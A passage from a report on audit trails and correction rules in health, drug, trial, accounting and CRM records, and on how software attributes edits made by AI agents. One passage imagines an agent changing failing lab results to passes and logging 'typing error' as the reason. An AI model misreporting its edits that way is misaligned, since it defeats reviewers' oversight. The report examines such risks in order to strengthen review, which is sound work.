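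If the clinic agrees, it must at least identify the affected records and amend them by "appending or otherwise providing a link to the location of the amendment", in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). It must also tell Ellen that it has accepted the amendment. With her agreement, it must make reasonable efforts to inform the people she names, according to the same section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), because a specialist who received the chart last month still has the old version.

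The clinic can refuse if, for example, it believes the chart is accurate and complete. Ellen can then submit a statement of disagreement, and the clinic can write a rebuttal. The clinic has to attach or link her request, its refusal and any disagreement or rebuttal to the disputed record, so refusing a request can leave more in the chart than accepting it.

The regulation requires the clinic to add to the record but doesn't expressly forbid removing the original information. By contrast, 21 CFR Part 11, the Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records, prohibits changes that obscure earlier entries. MICA advises doctors not to remove or destroy the original information when they grant an amendment request.

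Section 164.526 also applies only when a patient asks for an amendment. If Ellen's doctor notices the mistake first and tells an agent to fix it, the section doesn't apply, even if the agent changes the same sentence.

### When Medicare reviews a chart

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, pays contractors to check whether charts support the bills from hospitals and doctors. Its *Program Integrity Manual* sets rules for how these reviewers treat late entries and corrections. The rules cover changes that clinicians make on their own initiative, so they would apply to a chart that an agent corrected at a doctor's request.

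A late entry, which the manual calls a "delayed entry", records something the clinician left out at the time. A correction changes something already in the chart. In both cases, the clinician must permanently label the entry as late or as a correction and give its date and author. The chart must also "clearly identify all original content". On paper, a clinician normally does this by drawing a single line through the mistake, so that it stays readable, and signing and dating the change.

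For electronic charts, the manual requires a "reliable means" of identifying the original content, the modified content, and the date and author of each modification. Reviewers must disregard entries that don't meet these requirements, even if Medicare then denies payment. Hospitals therefore have a financial reason to keep corrections traceable, at least in charts that Medicare might request.

This requirement applies to the documents the reviewer receives. If a hospital's software keeps every version of a note but prints only the latest one, the reviewer can't tell that the note was corrected, so the hospital has to send the earlier version too.

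### Kept, retrievable and visible originals

"Preserving the original" can mean very different things for the next person who opens the chart. Suppose Dr. Patel, a lung specialist, opens Ellen's chart a month after the correction.

| What the system does with the original | Where it is | What Dr. Patel has to do to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | In an archive or an old database version | Ask an administrator, who may need the vendor's help |
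| Makes it retrievable | Behind a link to earlier versions | Notice that someone changed the note, then open the link |
| Makes it visible | On the page, next to the correction | Read the note |

A note with a visible original might look like this (the text is constructed):

> **Progress note, 3 November 2026, 14:20**
> Cough for two weeks. Smokes one pack a day. Chest X-ray today.
> *Signed: Daniel Reyes, MD*
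>
> **Addendum, 19 November 2026, 09:05**
> Correction at the patient's request: she stopped smoking in 2019.
> *Signed: Daniel Reyes, MD*

Other software might show only the corrected sentence, with a label such as "edited 19 November" that opens the earlier version. Without the label, the original would still be retrievable in principle, but Dr. Patel would have no reason to look for it.

Medicare requires the original text to stay visible when a paper chart is corrected. For an electronic chart, a hospital only has to label the correction clearly and provide a reliable way to find the earlier text. HIPAA allows a patient's amendment to be either appended to the record or linked from it. Appending normally keeps the old sentence and the correction on the same page. With a link, the reader may see the old sentence first and miss the correction, which is the worse mistake for Ellen.

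Keeping the original text visible makes a chart with years of addenda tedious to read, and someone in a hurry may stop at the old sentence. The risk is greater when the same information appears in several places. Dr. Reyes may have copied the smoking history into three later notes, and the chart probably also has a separate smoking-status field. An addendum to the November note changes none of these. An agent that summarises the chart for Dr. Patel could find five statements that Ellen smokes and one that she doesn't.

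Someone checking an agent's edits can rely on retrievable originals if they already know which notes the agent changed. Otherwise, they need visible corrections or a list of changes from the audit log.

### What certified software has to record

Whether a clinic can do any of this depends on its software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs a certification program for health record software. The program is voluntary for developers, but hospitals and many doctors need certified software to avoid lower Medicare payments, so the main products are certified.

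The program's privacy and security criteria are in section 170.315(d) of the federal health regulations. Four of them concern changes to a chart:

| Criterion | What the software must be able to do |
|---|---|
| (d)(2) Auditable events and tamper-resistance | Log actions on health information by default, record whether the log is on or off, and detect any alteration of the log |
| (d)(3) Audit reports | Let a user create a report for a chosen period and sort the entries |
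| (d)(4) Amendments | Let a user select the affected record and attach or link an accepted amendment, or a refused request and the refusal |
| (d)(10) Auditing actions on health information | Log actions on health information by default and detect any alteration of the log, without the extra status records in (d)(2) |

Under both logging criteria, the software itself must not be able to change, overwrite or delete the logged actions. If it allows logging to be turned off, only a limited set of users may do so. An agent working under an ordinary doctor's login therefore shouldn't be able to edit a chart and then alter or delete the record of that edit in the log.

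The criteria rely on ASTM E2147, a technical standard for audit logs in health systems, for the content of each entry. An entry identifies the patient, the user, the time, the type of action and the data involved. The standard also calls for a pointer to the "original data state" when the action is a change, and to the deleted information when it is a deletion.

In a CRM history, an entry might show "32 kg" beside "23 kg". A health record log might show only that a user changed the weight, with a pointer to an earlier version stored elsewhere. To read the old weight, someone has to follow the pointer, and the earlier version must still be there. The standard therefore guarantees less to a person reading the log than its wording suggests. It fits the "kept" row in the table above most closely, and the old value is "retrievable" only if the hospital gives someone a practical way to open the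 earlier version.

The amendment criterion requires a feature for handling patients' requests, but it doesn't require clinicians or agents to use that feature for other corrections. Certified software can therefore let a doctor edit a smoking-status field directly and record the change only in the log.

### HTI-5 and the plan to drop the criteria

In December 2025, ONC proposed to remove all four criteria. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as the HTI-5 proposed rule, was part of the Trump administration's deregulation program. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed all 13 privacy and security criteria for removal, including those on login controls and encryption. In total, the proposal would have removed 34 of 60 certification criteria and revised seven.

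According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC argued that software makers had widely adopted these capabilities and no longer needed certification to maintain them. National Law Review's *The HTI-5 Proposed Rules* (2026) adds that ONC wanted to remove criteria that were outdated or duplicated other regulations. The argument is somewhat persuasive, since HIPAA separately requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that hold health information, and a hospital would presumably not buy software that made this impossible.

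But HIPAA puts that duty on the hospital, which usually doesn't write its own software. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* points out that the criteria had served as a baseline check that products had capabilities such as audit logging. Drummond certifies health software, so it has a business interest in the program, but its point is sound, because without certification each hospital would have to check the log itself or trust the vendor.

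Healthcare providers made this objection to ONC. They feared that developers would drop the features to save money and leave providers to discover the loss themselves, according to comments that Gayed (2026) quotes second-hand in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investor newsletter. Small and rural providers worried most, because they have the least power to get such features written into a contract.

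ONC kept the privacy and security criteria in its health IT certification program after most commenters opposed its plan to remove them. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule removes 14 of the program's 60 criteria and revises seven. The other 39 stay as they are. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health record software, welcomed ONC's decision not to adopt some proposals that had concerned it, but didn't name them.

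The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office. One of the changes doesn't apply until 2030.

The rule does remove a requirement about AI. Certified software with predictive tools, such as a score for a patient's risk of sepsis, had to show clinicians "model cards" that explained how developers had trained and tested the model and who had paid for it. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC has dropped the cards, along with certification audits of how developers monitor their models. According to Gayed, ONC had seen no benefits that justified the cost. But model cards described a tool in general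 and never showed which sentences in Ellen's chart came from an AI, so removing them doesn't change what a reader can learn about a particular edit.

The audit criteria may matter more as agents gain the ability to write to charts, because an agent's mistake in a chart can misinform everyone who opens it later. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it wants future requirements for health data APIs to "move beyond read-only interactions". It also mentions that developers could combine those APIs with the Model Context Protocol, the standard that already connects agents to CRM products.

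### Who can read the audit log

A clinician who opens an amended note may see an addendum or a list of earlier versions. The full audit log is usually in a different part of the software, open to privacy officers and system administrators. One reason is that the log records views of the chart as well as changes, so a week in hospital can produce thousands of entries, nearly all irrelevant to a doctor who wants to know whether a patient smokes. Another is that the log shows what each employee did and when, and hospitals don't want all staff to be able to browse that information.

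HIPAA gives patients a right to copies of the records that a provider uses to make decisions about them, such as notes and test results, but hospitals generally don't treat the audit log as part of those records. In 2011, HHS proposed giving patients a right to a report of everyone who had viewed their electronic records, but it never adopted the proposal and later said it would withdraw it.

*HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (Alder, 2026) reported in November that HHS had changed the HIPAA Privacy Rule again, nearly six years after proposing the changes. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) says providers will have 15 days to give patients access to their records, and patients will be able to have them sent to a personal health app for free. Ellen could therefore spot the smoking error sooner, but her copy of the chart still wouldn't list who had edited it.

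Patients who get the audit trail for their chart often get it by suing. In *Vargas v. Lee* (2019), a malpractice case, a New York appeals court ordered a hospital to hand over part of a patient's audit trail. Getting a court order is a slow way to check whether someone changed a sentence, and the patient has to suspect a change first.

As with salary changes in HR systems, the person who can open the log often can't tell whether the edit is correct. If an agent changed "stopped smoking in 2019" to "smokes", the privacy officer would see a valid edit made under a valid login, and would need Dr. Reyes to spot the error.

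### Notes that AI drafts

The most common use of AI in medical charts is the ambient scribe, software that records the conversation during a visit, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft a note from the transcript. The doctor then edits and signs the draft. The chart may end up with only the signed note, without the recording, transcript or draft.

The amendment rules described above don't clearly require a hospital to keep the draft. They cover changes to an existing record, and a doctor who rewrites a draft before signing is still writing the record. Whether an earlier version survives depends on where the doctor edits the draft. If the software puts the draft in the health record system first, the system may log the doctor's changes and keep the original text. If the doctor edits the draft in the scribe vendor's own app, the health record system may receive only the finished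 note, in which case its audit log has no earlier version. The vendor may still have the draft, for as long as its contract with the hospital allows.

Suppose Ellen told Dr. Reyes she sometimes has chest pain when climbing stairs, but the signed note has "no chest pain". If the clinic has the AI's draft, it can see whether the AI made the mistake and Dr. Reyes missed it, or whether he introduced it while editing. With the transcript, it can also check what Ellen said. If it has only the signed note and Ellen's objection, it can still append a correction, but it can't tell whether the software is making the same mistake in other charts.

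It is reasonable to object to keeping drafts, because they contain errors that doctors have already caught and a later reader might mistake a rejected sentence for a finding. Recordings are even more sensitive, because people say things during a visit that don't belong in a chart. A hospital could keep drafts outside the chart for a limited time and let only a few people read them. In the earlier table's terms, the drafts would be kept but not visible, which seems right for text that no clinician has approved.

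Some vendors help doctors check a draft before signing it. Abridge, which makes ambient scribes, lets a doctor select a passage and see the part of the conversation it came from. This makes an invented sentence easier to catch, but a doctor who opens the chart a year later may not have access to the conversation.

There is little public evidence on how long hospitals keep AI drafts or how often anyone looks at them again. In a November 2025 lawsuit, a patient of Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, alleges that an ambient scribe recorded his visit without his consent and that his chart then contained a statement that he had consented. If the allegation is true, an amendment could correct the chart but wouldn't explain how the statement got there. The AI draft might show whether the software wrote it.

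### How charts mark AI authorship

A signed note normally carries the doctor's name whether or not an AI wrote the first version. Medicare's conditions for hospitals require the person responsible for a service to authenticate the entry about it, so the signature shows who takes responsibility for the text, not who or what composed it. Some hospitals add a standard sentence saying that AI helped with the note, but it doesn't show whether the doctor rewrote the draft or signed it unread.

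Two state laws address related problems, but neither requires providers to keep the AI's original wording. Since January 2025, California has required providers to put a disclaimer on messages about a patient's health that they produce with generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A Texas law that took effect in September 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell patients and to review the records it creates. California's exception is sensible for patients who want to know whether a person checked the message, but less helpful for a hospital investigating an error, because reviewed messages do not need the disclaimer.

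HL7 has been working on labels that software can read. Its FHIR standard already has a type of item called Provenance, which describes where another item came from. For a note that an AI drafted and Dr. Reyes corrected, the data could work like this:

1. The scribe saves version 1 of the note. A Provenance item identifies the software as its author.
2. Dr. Reyes edits the note and saves version 2. A second Provenance item names him and identifies version 1 as the text he revised.
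3. Dr. Patel's software reads the second item, shows that the note began as an AI draft, and requests version 1 if she wants to compare them.

HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* builds on this by describing how to tag data that an AI produced or influenced, and how to use Provenance to identify the model and any person who checked its output. A tag is easy to add and lets software find every tagged note in a chart. Provenance gives more detail, but each product that handles the note has to create it correctly and pass it on.

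The third step also works only if the server still has version 1. Since FHIR makes version support optional, a Provenance item can point to a draft that nobody can open. Because systems usually store a note as one document, a tag on the document can't show which sentences the AI wrote. Dr. Patel could learn that an AI had helped with Ellen's note but not whether "no chest pain" came from the AI or from Dr. Reyes.

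## Original values in drug, clinical-trial and accounting records

Since 1997, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required companies that keep their official drug records on computers to have an audit trail, a log of changes that does much the same job as a field history. Clinical-trial regulators, tax offices and financial authorities have similar rules, which are also meant to preserve the original value when someone changes a record.

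Suppose Anna Keller, an analyst at a drug company, tests a batch of tablets that must contain between 95% and 105% of the amount on the label. She enters a result of 94.1%, and fifteen minutes later she changes it to 95.1%, so the batch now passes. She may have mistyped the first figure, or she may have changed a correct one because she knew the company badly needed the batch. If the software had overwritten 94.1%, nobody would know to ask her about the change.

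### The FDA's audit trail requirement

The requirement is in section 11.10(e) of 21 CFR Part 11, under *Controls for closed systems* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A closed system is one where the people responsible for the records also control who can log in.

| Wording | What it means for Anna's result |
|---|---|
| "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" | The software writes the entry and adds the time, and Anna can't alter it |
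| "independently record" | The entry appears whether or not Anna wants one |
| "create, modify, or delete" | The trail covers the first entry of 94.1%, the change to 95.1% and any later deletion |
| "shall not obscure previously recorded information" | An inspector can still read 94.1% |
| "at least as long as that required for the subject electronic records" | If the company must keep the test result for five years, it must keep the trail for five years too |
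| "available for agency review and copying" | An FDA inspector can read the trail and take a copy |

A standard Salesforce history would fail several of these tests, for example because it disappears along with a deleted record.

Section 11.10(e) doesn't require a reason for the change or mention the operator's name, although neighbouring paragraphs require companies to limit access to authorised people and to hold them responsible for what they do under their electronic signatures. The audit trail has to cover "operator entries and actions", a phrase written when operators were people. An agent that edits lab results through an API probably counts as an operator too, and a company would be unwise to build its software as if it didn't.

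### What the FDA enforces

Drug companies complained that Part 11 was expensive and discouraged new technology. In its 2003 guidance, *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures*, FDA said that it would interpret the rule narrowly, that it did not intend to enforce the audit trail requirement while it re-examined Part 11, and that it expected to start revising the rule. Twenty-three years later, the guidance and the audit trail requirement, 11.10(e), are both still in place.

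A company without an audit trail can still break rules that the FDA enforces. The agency enforces Part 11's limits on who can use a system and alter a record. It also enforces what it calls predicate rules, the separate requirements that a company keep certain records. Some of these protect original values. For laboratory safety studies, such as animal tests of a new drug, section 58.130(e) requires more than the Part 11 audit-trail rule that the FDA has set aside. A change must leave the original entry readable and come with a reason, a date and the identity of the person responsible.

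Anna's test falls under the manufacturing rules, which require a laboratory to keep complete data from its tests. If she deleted the 94.1% result, the FDA could act against the company under those rules without citing Part 11. The guidance advises companies to base decisions about audit trails on a risk assessment, and says trails are particularly appropriate where users routinely create, modify or delete regulated records. Anna does this in her job, and so would an agent if the company gave it the same work.

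### Corrections in clinical trials

In a clinical trial, the sponsor, usually a drug company, pays for the study, and an investigator, usually a doctor, runs it at a hospital. The main international guideline for sponsors and investigators is E6(R3), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and industry. The EU has applied its main text since July 2025, and the FDA published it as non-binding guidance that September. The current EU edition has a second annex on trials that use remote visits or data from ordinary health records.

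Suppose a nurse writes down a patient's blood pressure as 152, and a coordinator types 125 into the trial database. A week later, someone corrects it to 152. Under E6(R3), the database should document both the initial entry of 125 and the change, with a reason "where appropriate". Nobody should turn off the audit trail, and people may modify it only in rare cases, such as when it accidentally contains a patient's personal information. They have to log and justify any such modification.

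E6(R3) goes further than the FDA's sentence because it also calls for source records from around the time of the original entry that support the new value. Here that means the nurse's note; a coordinator's memory a week later would be weak evidence. Under the guideline, the trail should also attribute each correction to the "person or computerised system" that made it, which clearly covers corrections made by an agent.

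Under the guideline, a sponsor should also not have exclusive control of the data in the trial's collection software. A sponsor with a drug to sell has an interest in the results, and with exclusive control it might make changes that nobody could detect. The sponsor also should not change what an investigator entered unless the change is justified and documented and the investigator has agreed in advance. A company has the same problem on a smaller scale if it lets an agent both edit records and administer their history.

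### Annex 11 and its unfinished revision

Annex 11 of the European guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers computer systems in drug factories. The version in force is the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011). It is milder than 11.10(e) in one way, since companies only have to consider building in an audit trail, based on a risk assessment. It is stricter in another, since it calls for a documented reason whenever someone changes or deletes relevant data. It also calls for regular reviews of audit trails.

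In a talk on the planned revision, Danish medicines inspector Alstrup (2024) showed the same factory record in three forms and asked why inspectors should accept the electronic one. If Anna crossed out 94.1% on paper, the figure would stay readable, as it would in a medical chart, but software has to be designed to keep the original value.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S, an association of drug inspectorates from around the world, published a draft revision in July 2025. It describes an audit trail in much more detail:

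- Each entry shows the user, what changed, the old and new values, and the date and time.
- When someone changes a value, the software automatically asks for the reason and stores it.
- No user can edit the trail. Only an administrator who takes no part in the factory's regulated work can switch it off, and doing so creates an entry.
- Users can sort and search the trail, or export it to a program that can.

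The draft requires software to log "all manual user interactions". That phrase describes Anna typing a result better than it describes an agent sending the same result through an API. A company could argue that the agent's edit wasn't manual and didn't have to be logged, even though agents' edits most need a log. ICH's wording avoids this problem.

The revision is not yet in force, so companies still work under the 2011 text. According to PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025), the consultation ran until 7 October 2025. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from a conference in April that the drafters had sorted about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 but still had to review them in detail. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text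 to the Commission. PIC/S revised its guide in September 2026, but only to update an annex on samples, and had not announced a new Annex 11 by mid-November.

A new Annex 22 on artificial intelligence is on the same schedule and may determine how much of this work, if any, a language model can do. Paris reports that many commenters asked regulators to judge each use of such models by its risks rather than ban them outright.

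### Three bookkeeping rules

Accountants preserved original values long before they had software. If a bookkeeper records an invoice for €1,190 as €1,910, they usually leave the wrong entry in place, add a second entry that cancels it and then enter the right amount. Anyone reading the books can see the mistake and the correction without a separate history.

Section 146(4) of Germany's tax code prohibits altering an entry in the books so that its original content can no longer be ascertained. It also prohibits changes that leave it uncertain whether they were made at the start or only later. An agent that replaced €1,910 with €1,190 without keeping the old figure would break the first prohibition. If it also made the corrected figure look as though it had been there from the start, it would break the second.

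For financial years starting on or after 1 April 2023, Indian companies that keep their books in accounting software may use only products that record an audit trail of every transaction, create a dated edit log of each change, and don't allow the trail to be disabled. The company's auditor must report every year whether the feature operated all year for all transactions and whether anyone tampered with it. Auditors also look for changes made directly in the underlying database, which a log in the accounting program may miss. An agent with database access could make such a change without opening the accounting program.

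Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) used to require broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or their clients, to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, a firm can choose to keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail instead. The trail has to include every modification and deletion, identify the individual who made it "if applicable", and let the firm recreate the original record. Unlike the older kind of storage, this option lets an agent change a stored record, and the firm then relies on the trail to recover what was there before.

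| Rule | What happens to the original | Reason for the change | Who has to read the trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 11.10(e) | Must stay readable | Not mentioned | Nobody, but inspectors may |
| ICH E6(R3) | Must stay documented | Where appropriate | Trial staff, in a planned review |
| Annex 11 (2011) | Depends on a risk assessment | Required | The company, regularly |
| Annex 11 draft | Trail keeps old and new values | Required, and the software asks for it | A colleague from outside the work, normally before the batch goes on sale |
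| German tax code, section 146(4) | Must stay ascertainable | Not mentioned | Nobody |
| Indian accounting rule | Log must record each change | Not mentioned | The auditor checks that the log was on |
| SEC Rule 17a-4, audit-trail option | Firm must be able to recreate it | Not mentioned | Nobody |

### Reading the trail

If nobody reads an audit trail, it helps only after someone becomes suspicious for another reason. The European and clinical-trial rules therefore make reading it a separate duty, which the industry calls audit trail review.

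Under the Annex 11 draft, a factory should have a written procedure that sets out who reviews the audit trail, which parts they read and when. The reviewer should not have been directly involved in the work. Because reading every entry "may not be effective", the reviewer should concentrate on the riskiest data and look for warning signs such as repeated tests, omissions and unauthorised departures from the process. Verifying the reasons for changes is a key part of the review. The review should normally take place before the company releases the batch, while it can still keep bad tablets off the market.

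In Anna's case, a colleague might filter the week's trail for results changed after the first entry. The change from 94.1% to 95.1% would stand out because it crossed the limit. The colleague would read Anna's reason, perhaps "typing error", and then check the instrument's output to see which figure it had produced.

Practice varies a good deal. Laboratories usually work from a checklist, according to *Executing the Audit Trail Review*, in which experts from industry and inspectorates answer questions. *Audit Trail Review by the QP*, a related set of answers, says that an entry without a reason counts as a deficiency if the software could record reasons. It also advises companies to decide in advance whom a reviewer should tell about a discrepancy.

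Choosing which entries to review by risk is sensible when people do the work, because a laboratory knows from experience which results its staff might be tempted to change. An agent's mistakes are harder to predict, which also makes it harder for a CRM administrator to choose which fields to track. ICH's approach is to adjust the review during the trial based on experience. This would also work for agents, as long as someone occasionally reviews the entries that seem safe.

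### What inspectors have found

Published FDA warning letters show how these controls fail. At Interpharm Praha, a Czech company, the audit trail was on and recorded what the staff did. *Comprehensive Data Manipulation* reports that more than 5,000 of about 9,000 entries concerned actions such as deleting data or integrating peaks by hand. The laboratory's instruments draw a peak for each substance in a sample, and the area under the peak shows how much of the substance there is. An analyst who decides by hand where the peak begins and ends can change the result. There can be good reasons to do that, but even a brief review should have raised questions about thousands of such entries, and the laboratory apparently carried on despite the evidence in its audit trail.

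Ofni Systems' *Warning Letter no audit trail function was enabled* reproduces part of an FDA letter about a folder named "Test", where analysts could save and delete data. Because nobody had enabled the audit trail for that folder, the company could not establish what its analysts had tested, who had done it or when they had deleted the files. A laboratory could use such a folder to test a sample unofficially, then run the official test only if the result was acceptable. The official record would then have a complete audit trail but still be misleading.

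These problems still occur. In an April 2026 warning letter, the FDA (2026) described a company where analysts shared one username and password for the equipment that tested drugs for impurities. The analysts could also modify and delete data. Inspectors found deleted test sequences in the computer's recycle bin, which is a poor substitute for an audit trail because someone can empty it. The company blamed an employee who had broken its procedures and a software update that let users bypass access restrictions, but the FDA found the response inadequate.

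After such findings, the FDA expects more than a promise to turn on the audit trail. *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion* reports that the FDA wrote to Fareva Amboise on 10 April 2026 and asked how the company would ensure that it always keeps original data and how it reviews its audit trails. *Equipment Qualification, Computer System Validation and Audit Trail* describes another case, in which a company had files with wrong timestamps and no audit trail, and the FDA asked how anyone could trace them.

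### Whether the new value is right

Because Anna's company keeps the original result, a colleague can see that she changed it, ask her about it and restore 94.1% if she was wrong. Knowing that others can see the change may also discourage Anna from making a dishonest one.

But the trail holds two numbers and can't show which, if either, is correct. It would look the same if she had fixed a typing error, altered a true result to save the batch, or weighed the sample badly so that both figures were wrong. The instrument's output could distinguish the first two cases, but someone would have to test the tablets again to detect the third.

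The original value can also be false. *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations, records refusal*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a microbiologist who recorded collecting routine samples and later admitted that nobody had taken them. An audit trail would have preserved the false entry. If a colleague had later corrected it, the trail would have shown someone altering an original record, which looks worse than leaving it alone.

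The regulators don't treat an audit trail as proof of accuracy, and the accuracy checks they describe need information from outside the trail. Annex 11 covers accuracy in a separate section, which calls for another person or validated software to double-check critical data entered by hand. ICH expects people monitoring a trial to compare the reported data with the source records, and lets them check a sample.

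An agent could therefore make a wrong edit that meets every rule in the table above. If it changed 94.1% to 95.1% and entered "typing error" in the required reason field, the trail would be complete, but the only support for that reason would be the agent's own statement. A reviewer can learn more from several original values together than from one. If an agent corrected 40 results and every correction turned a failure into a pass, typing errors would be a poor explanation, because correcting them should also turn some passes into failures. A reviewer can notice this pattern only if the trail keeps all 40 old values.

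### CRM records that the rules don't cover

These rules don't cover most of what a sales or support team keeps in its software, such as a deal's owner, stage and expected close date, a salesperson's notes on a customer, a contact's phone number and the priority of an ordinary support ticket. A close date is a forecast, so changing it doesn't change the company's books. Even a drug company can keep such records without following Part 11, because the FDA's guidance excludes records that no FDA rule requires it to keep.

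Whether these rules apply depends more on a record's content than on the product that stores it. If a patient reports a discoloured tablet in a support ticket, the manufacturing rules require the drug company to keep a record of the complaint, so Part 11 can apply to the ticket. A German company that writes its invoices in its CRM has tax records there. A broker-dealer's CRM may hold messages to clients that the SEC requires the firm to preserve. An administrator therefore can't exempt or include the whole CRM without checking what people store in it.

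At an ordinary company, none of these rules would cover the 70 changes in the running example. The agent could overwrite the departing salesperson's notes and delete the two contacts, and the rules would not require the company to keep the originals. If the CRM met the standard of the Annex 11 draft anyway, the sales manager could read the old descriptions and see what the agent had deleted. But a deal that the agent postponed by mistake would look like the other 24 until the manager compared them with the list.

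## Who a history names as the editor, and why the change was made

Even a history that keeps every old value can leave it unclear who made a change. Most products record one editor's name per history entry. When an agent edits a record, there are at least two candidates, the person who asked for the work and the program that did it.

Suppose the sales manager in the running example is Ruth Adler, and her agent has the name Deal Assistant. When the agent postpones a close date, the entry could show any of four editors:

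| Editor in the entry | What a reader can infer | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Adler | The edit came through Ruth's login and was within her permissions | Whether Ruth made the edit herself, or even saw it |
| Integration User | A program made the edit | Which program it was, and who asked for the edit |
| Deal Assistant | Which agent made the edit | Who asked for it |
| Deal Assistant on behalf of Ruth Adler | Which agent made the edit, and for whom | Whether Ruth approved this particular edit |

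"Integration User" is a typical name for a service account, a login for a program rather than a person. Several programs often share one. If the agent, the contact form on the company's website and a nightly import from the invoicing software all use the same account, a reader can't tell their edits apart.

The name in the history usually depends on how the agent logs in. When Ruth connects an agent to the CRM, she logs in and agrees to give it access. The CRM then issues a token, a temporary key that the agent sends with each request. The CRM treats those requests as Ruth's and puts her name in the history. This is easy to set up because nobody has to create an account for the agent. A design paper from Microsoft describes the drawback, using an employee it calls Maya as an example. The logs record the agent's actions as Maya's, with no sign that an AI was involved, and the company's access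 policies can't treat the agent's activity differently from hers.

Glean makes AI agents for workplaces. By default, the agents' actions appear under the name of the person who triggered them. If an administrator gives an agent its own account, its actions appear under that account, and Glean separately logs the person or schedule that triggered them, according to its documentation. Someone reading the record would then see which agent made a change, but might have to ask for Glean's log to find out who or what triggered it.

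Some agents have no single user whose login they could borrow. Anthropic's product Claude Tag puts the model Claude in a channel shared by many people. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* explains that Claude therefore needs its own accounts for the team's tools. If three colleagues work out a change in the channel, a history entry that names only one of them would be misleading.

A combined signature may also need more than two names, since agents can hand work to other agents. Snowflake sells a database that companies use to analyse their data. According to its *ACCESS_HISTORY view* (2026), in August 2026 it added a column to its access log that lists the agents acting for a user, from the nearest agent to the one at the top. For an agent from outside Snowflake, the column gives only the type, without a name or ID, so a reader could learn that an outside agent had used the data for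 Ruth but not which one.

### Rovo's edits in Jira

Jira records edits by Atlassian's AI assistant, Rovo, under the user's name. *When a Rovo agent updates a Jira issue*, a request in Atlassian's public tracker, describes a test in which a user asks the agent to change a ticket's story points, an estimate of the work involved, from 5 to 3. The agent proposes the change and the user clicks "Accept". The ticket's History tab then shows that the user updated the story points, just as it would if they had typed the number themselves.

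The customer accepts that the agent should work with the user's permissions, and asks only that the entry name the agent, followed by "on behalf of" and the user. The customer also says that companies' own custom agents have the same problem, even when they have names, and that there is no known workaround.

Atlassian's *Rovo agent permissions and governance* uses the phrase "on that person's behalf", but only to explain that the agent is limited to the user's permissions. Atlassian's *AI agents in Jira* advertises that a ticket's history includes the agent updates that users have approved, but a reader of the history can't tell those updates from edits that people made by hand.

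The history names a different editor when an agent runs as part of an automation rule rather than in a chat. Freeman (2026) asked about this on Atlassian's forum, in *Does JIRA store ROVO as a User in the History?*, and an experienced user replied that the history then names the "rule actor", the account that the rule runs under. According to Atlassian's *Run Jira automation rules as another user*, this can be a real person, who then appears as the editor of every ticket the rule changes. That person may not have been working when the rule made the edits.

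Comments are an exception, because an agent can post them under its own profile. The user who answered Freeman also asks colleagues to mark text from Rovo with a robot emoji or the word "[Rovo]". That is a reasonable stopgap for comments and descriptions, but it doesn't work for fields that don't accept free text, such as due dates.

Automation can involve yet another person, the one who connected the agent to the rule. Atlassian's *Rovo agent invoked by manual trigger/playbook* describes a rule that a customer had set to act as whoever triggered it. But the agent searched with the permissions of the person who had connected it. The resulting comment linked to a restricted page that the person who triggered the rule couldn't open. Atlassian replied that it had designed agents to work this way because automations often run when no user is present.

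#### What changed in 2026

In June 2026, Atlassian began rolling out an "On behalf of" filter for its audit log. According to Atlassian's release notes (2026), organisation administrators can use it to find actions that one account performed for another user. The filter is in the administration site, so it doesn't help a project manager who opens a ticket's History tab.

It also helps only if the log contains the agent's edits. The reply to Freeman in March said the organisation's log showed when people created or invoked Rovo agents, but not the specific actions the agents took. Another Atlassian customer request, *Rovo Audit log*, says the log doesn't consistently capture even the start of a chat.

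Agent accounts are a bigger change. They give a Rovo agent its own identity, which administrators can add to groups and limit to certain projects. An Atlassian employee explained this in May in reply to *Discussing governance for Rovo agents within Automation flows* (Zimmerman, 2026), and said customers could try the accounts through an early access program. Atlassian's *Manage agents in your organization* describes how administrators grant an agent access to each app. *Atlassian lays groundwork for humans and AI agents to work* (Dotson, 2026) reports that in October Atlassian announced its Agentic Multiplayer Protocol, under which administrators assign each agent an identity with a defined authority and scope.

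An edit made through an agent's own account should appear under the agent's name. But the customer asked for Rovo to have a separate identity by default, even if no one has set up an account for a particular agent. Neither the filter nor the accounts clearly provide that. As of December 2026, Rovo may still have made an edit that a Jira history lists under a colleague's name.

The colleague may be able to settle the question. According to Atlassian's *Collaborate on work items with AI agents*, Jira keeps the agent's activity with the ticket, but only the user who worked with the agent can see it until they share it.

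### Source labels in HubSpot

HubSpot handles this better, at least for its own agents. The source column in a property's history has separate labels for different kinds of AI:

| Label | What made the change | Extra detail |
|---|---|---|
| Customer Agent | HubSpot's agent for dealing with customers | The name the company gave the agent |
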